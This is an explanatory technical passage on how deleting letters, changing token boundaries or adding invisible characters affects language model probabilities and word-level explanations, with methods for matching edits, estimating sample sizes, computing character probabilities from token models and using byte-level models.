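Deleting one letter from "severe" lowers the probability by 0.02. The same edit to "sister" lowers it by the same amount, so the model may just be slightly less confident about any text with a typo. After subtracting the effect of the matching edit to "sister", the letter in "severe" scores 0 and the whole word scores 0.24. The model evidently uses the word but does not need the deleted letter.

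We can test this explanation by deleting more letters. If the model is repairing "sevre", the fall should approach 0.25 as the word becomes impossible to recognise. If the fall stays near 0.02 when only "s" is left, the model is probably inferring the word from its context, or the underscore has its own effect. Asking the model to correct the note's spelling would show whether it can repair the word, but not whether it did so when judging the case.

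The comparison works only if the edits are alike. Here, "severe" and "sister" both have six letters and lose one from the inside. Matching the percentage of altered text is not enough. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing 5% of the characters in GPT-2's input changed its output about three times as much as replacing 5% of the tokens. One reason is that changing 5% of characters at random damages about 23% of five-letter words.

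Edits being compared should also add the same number of tokens. If "sevre" adds two tokens and "sistr" adds none, the edits differ in more than their location. When a service reports how many tokens each request used, an outside user can match edits this way without seeing the token boundaries. Matching matters even more to researchers who copy hidden values from a run on the clean text into a run on the damaged text. Chan and colleagues did this only for changes that kept the number of tokens the same, because otherwise the same position may hold different parts of the text in the two runs.

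Edits that seem harmless can also lower a model's performance. Romanou and colleagues added characters such as spaces, quotation marks and line breaks to the beginning and end of prompts, leaving the words unchanged. The most damaging of these additions lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 1.9 points and the smallest Llama's by 21.6. It is therefore better to try several edits to unimportant words and see how much their effects vary than to rely on one.

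If the service returns only a sampled answer, the tester has to estimate every probability in the table from repeated requests. With 40 answers for each version of the note, a fall from 0.90 to 0.65 would usually be distinguishable from chance. Detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.88 takes about 2,000 answers for each version, the number needed for the difference to be twice its standard error. Testing single letters can therefore require far more requests than the number of letters alone suggests.

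### Separating letters from boundaries

Someone who controls the token input can also change the boundaries without changing the text. Suppose the tokenizer has single tokens for "severe" and "sever", and deleting the last letter of "severe" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.70. We can also enter the full word as two tokens, "sever" and "e". If that gives 0.87, the fall of 0.20 splits into two parts:

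0.90 − 0.70 = (0.90 − 0.87) + (0.87 − 0.70) = 0.03 + 0.17

The new boundary accounts for 0.03, and removing the "e" after that accounts for 0.17. This split is approximate. Models often treat unusual cuts as misspellings, so the 0.03 may partly reflect imperfect repair of the word, and the experiment with the inserted "A" shows that boundaries can have different effects in damaged words. Testing several cuts of "severe" would show how much the result depends on the one we chose. We also can't conclude from the 0.17 that the model read the letter "e" as such, because "sever" is a word with its own meaning.

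For outside users, putting invisible characters between letters is a bad substitute for changing the token boundaries directly, even though the text looks the same. Zhuo and colleagues found that adding one invisible character after each visible one lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 94.1% to 43.4%, while splitting the text into characters lowered it only to 91.4%. The invisible characters are extra input that the model has to filter out.

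### Whether typos change word-level explanations

Character noise can also change an explanation that scores whole words. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used leave-one-out to score the words of 200 texts from each of three datasets. They then altered the texts, scored them again, and recorded how often the top-ranked word changed.

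Averaged over all kinds of noise, including typos and deleted or reordered words, the top word changed in 47.0% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa and in 12.5% for four Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For swapped and deleted characters, the rate was 72% to 74% lower for the larger models. The published averages imply that character noise alone changed the top word in roughly 60% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa and 15% for the larger models. The noise affected up to 20% of all characters.

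Most of these changes did not alter the decision. In cases where the predicted label stayed the same, Zhang and colleagues still found rates of about 47% for BERT and RoBERTa and between 7.5% and 13.3% for the others. An employee who corrects a typo in a record could therefore see a different reason for the same decision.

The low rates for the larger models may be partly an artefact, however. If a model is so confident that its probability stays at 1.00 whichever word is removed, every word scores zero, and the study's rule for ties ranks the leftmost word first. The explanation would then look stable under almost any edit but contain no information about what the model used. Restricting the comparison to unchanged labels doesn't exclude such ties. Reporting how often they occurred would show whether they matter.

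### Character probabilities from a token model

Boundaries also cause trouble at the end of a prompt, as GPT-2's stray space showed. Vieira and colleagues solve this by calculating probabilities for characters instead of tokens. A model assigns a probability to each sequence of tokens, and many sequences can spell the same text. The probability that a text begins with the characters s is therefore

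P(s) = Σ P(t)

where the sum runs over every token sequence t that spells out s and stops with the token that completes it. That last token may extend past the end of s. The probability that the next character is c follows from two such sums:

P(c after s) = P(s followed by c) / P(s)

GPT-2's tokenizer splits the end of the unfinished text "Hello, worl" into "wor" and "l", which rarely occur together. The model's most likely continuation from those tokens is "wide", giving "worlwide". The sum over token sequences that start with the same characters also includes the one with the ordinary token for "world". That sequence has about 98% of the total probability, so the next character is almost certainly "d".

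There are 36,608 token sequences for this short text, and the number can grow exponentially with the text's length. Vieira and colleagues keep only the most probable groups of sequences at each character, so the time needed is proportional to the length of the text. On four open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, keeping more than about eight groups reduced the error only slightly.

For erasure, this method is most useful on the output side. It can measure how likely an answer is to begin with "Houston", however the model splits the word into tokens. It also lets someone delete letters from the end of an unfinished text without creating a false token boundary there. But it needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which many closed services don't return. It also doesn't help much with an edit in the middle of a prompt, because summing over all the ways to split "sevre" doesn't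 restore the missing letter.

### Models that read bytes

A model without a tokenizer avoids some of these problems. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2025) describes one that splits text at spaces. A small network turns the bytes of each word into a single vector, a large network processes the sequence of word vectors, and another small network spells out the next word. The model performed about as well as token models at three sizes, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, when both were trained on the same data with the same amount of computation.

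Neitemeier and colleagues scrambled, replaced or deleted 10% of the characters in each word of the test questions, or put the questions in capitals. Both models lost accuracy, but the token model lost more than the byte-based model under every kind of change, and about three times as much when the questions were in capitals.

In this design, deleting a letter inside a word changes one word vector and leaves the number of vectors the same, which is an advantage for explanation. The other difficulties remain. Deleting the last letter of "severe" still produces a different word, "sever", the model can still recover "severe" from "sevre", and a heavily damaged text is still unlike the training data. Word boundaries also still matter, since deleting the space in "chest pain" would give the large network one vector instead of two.
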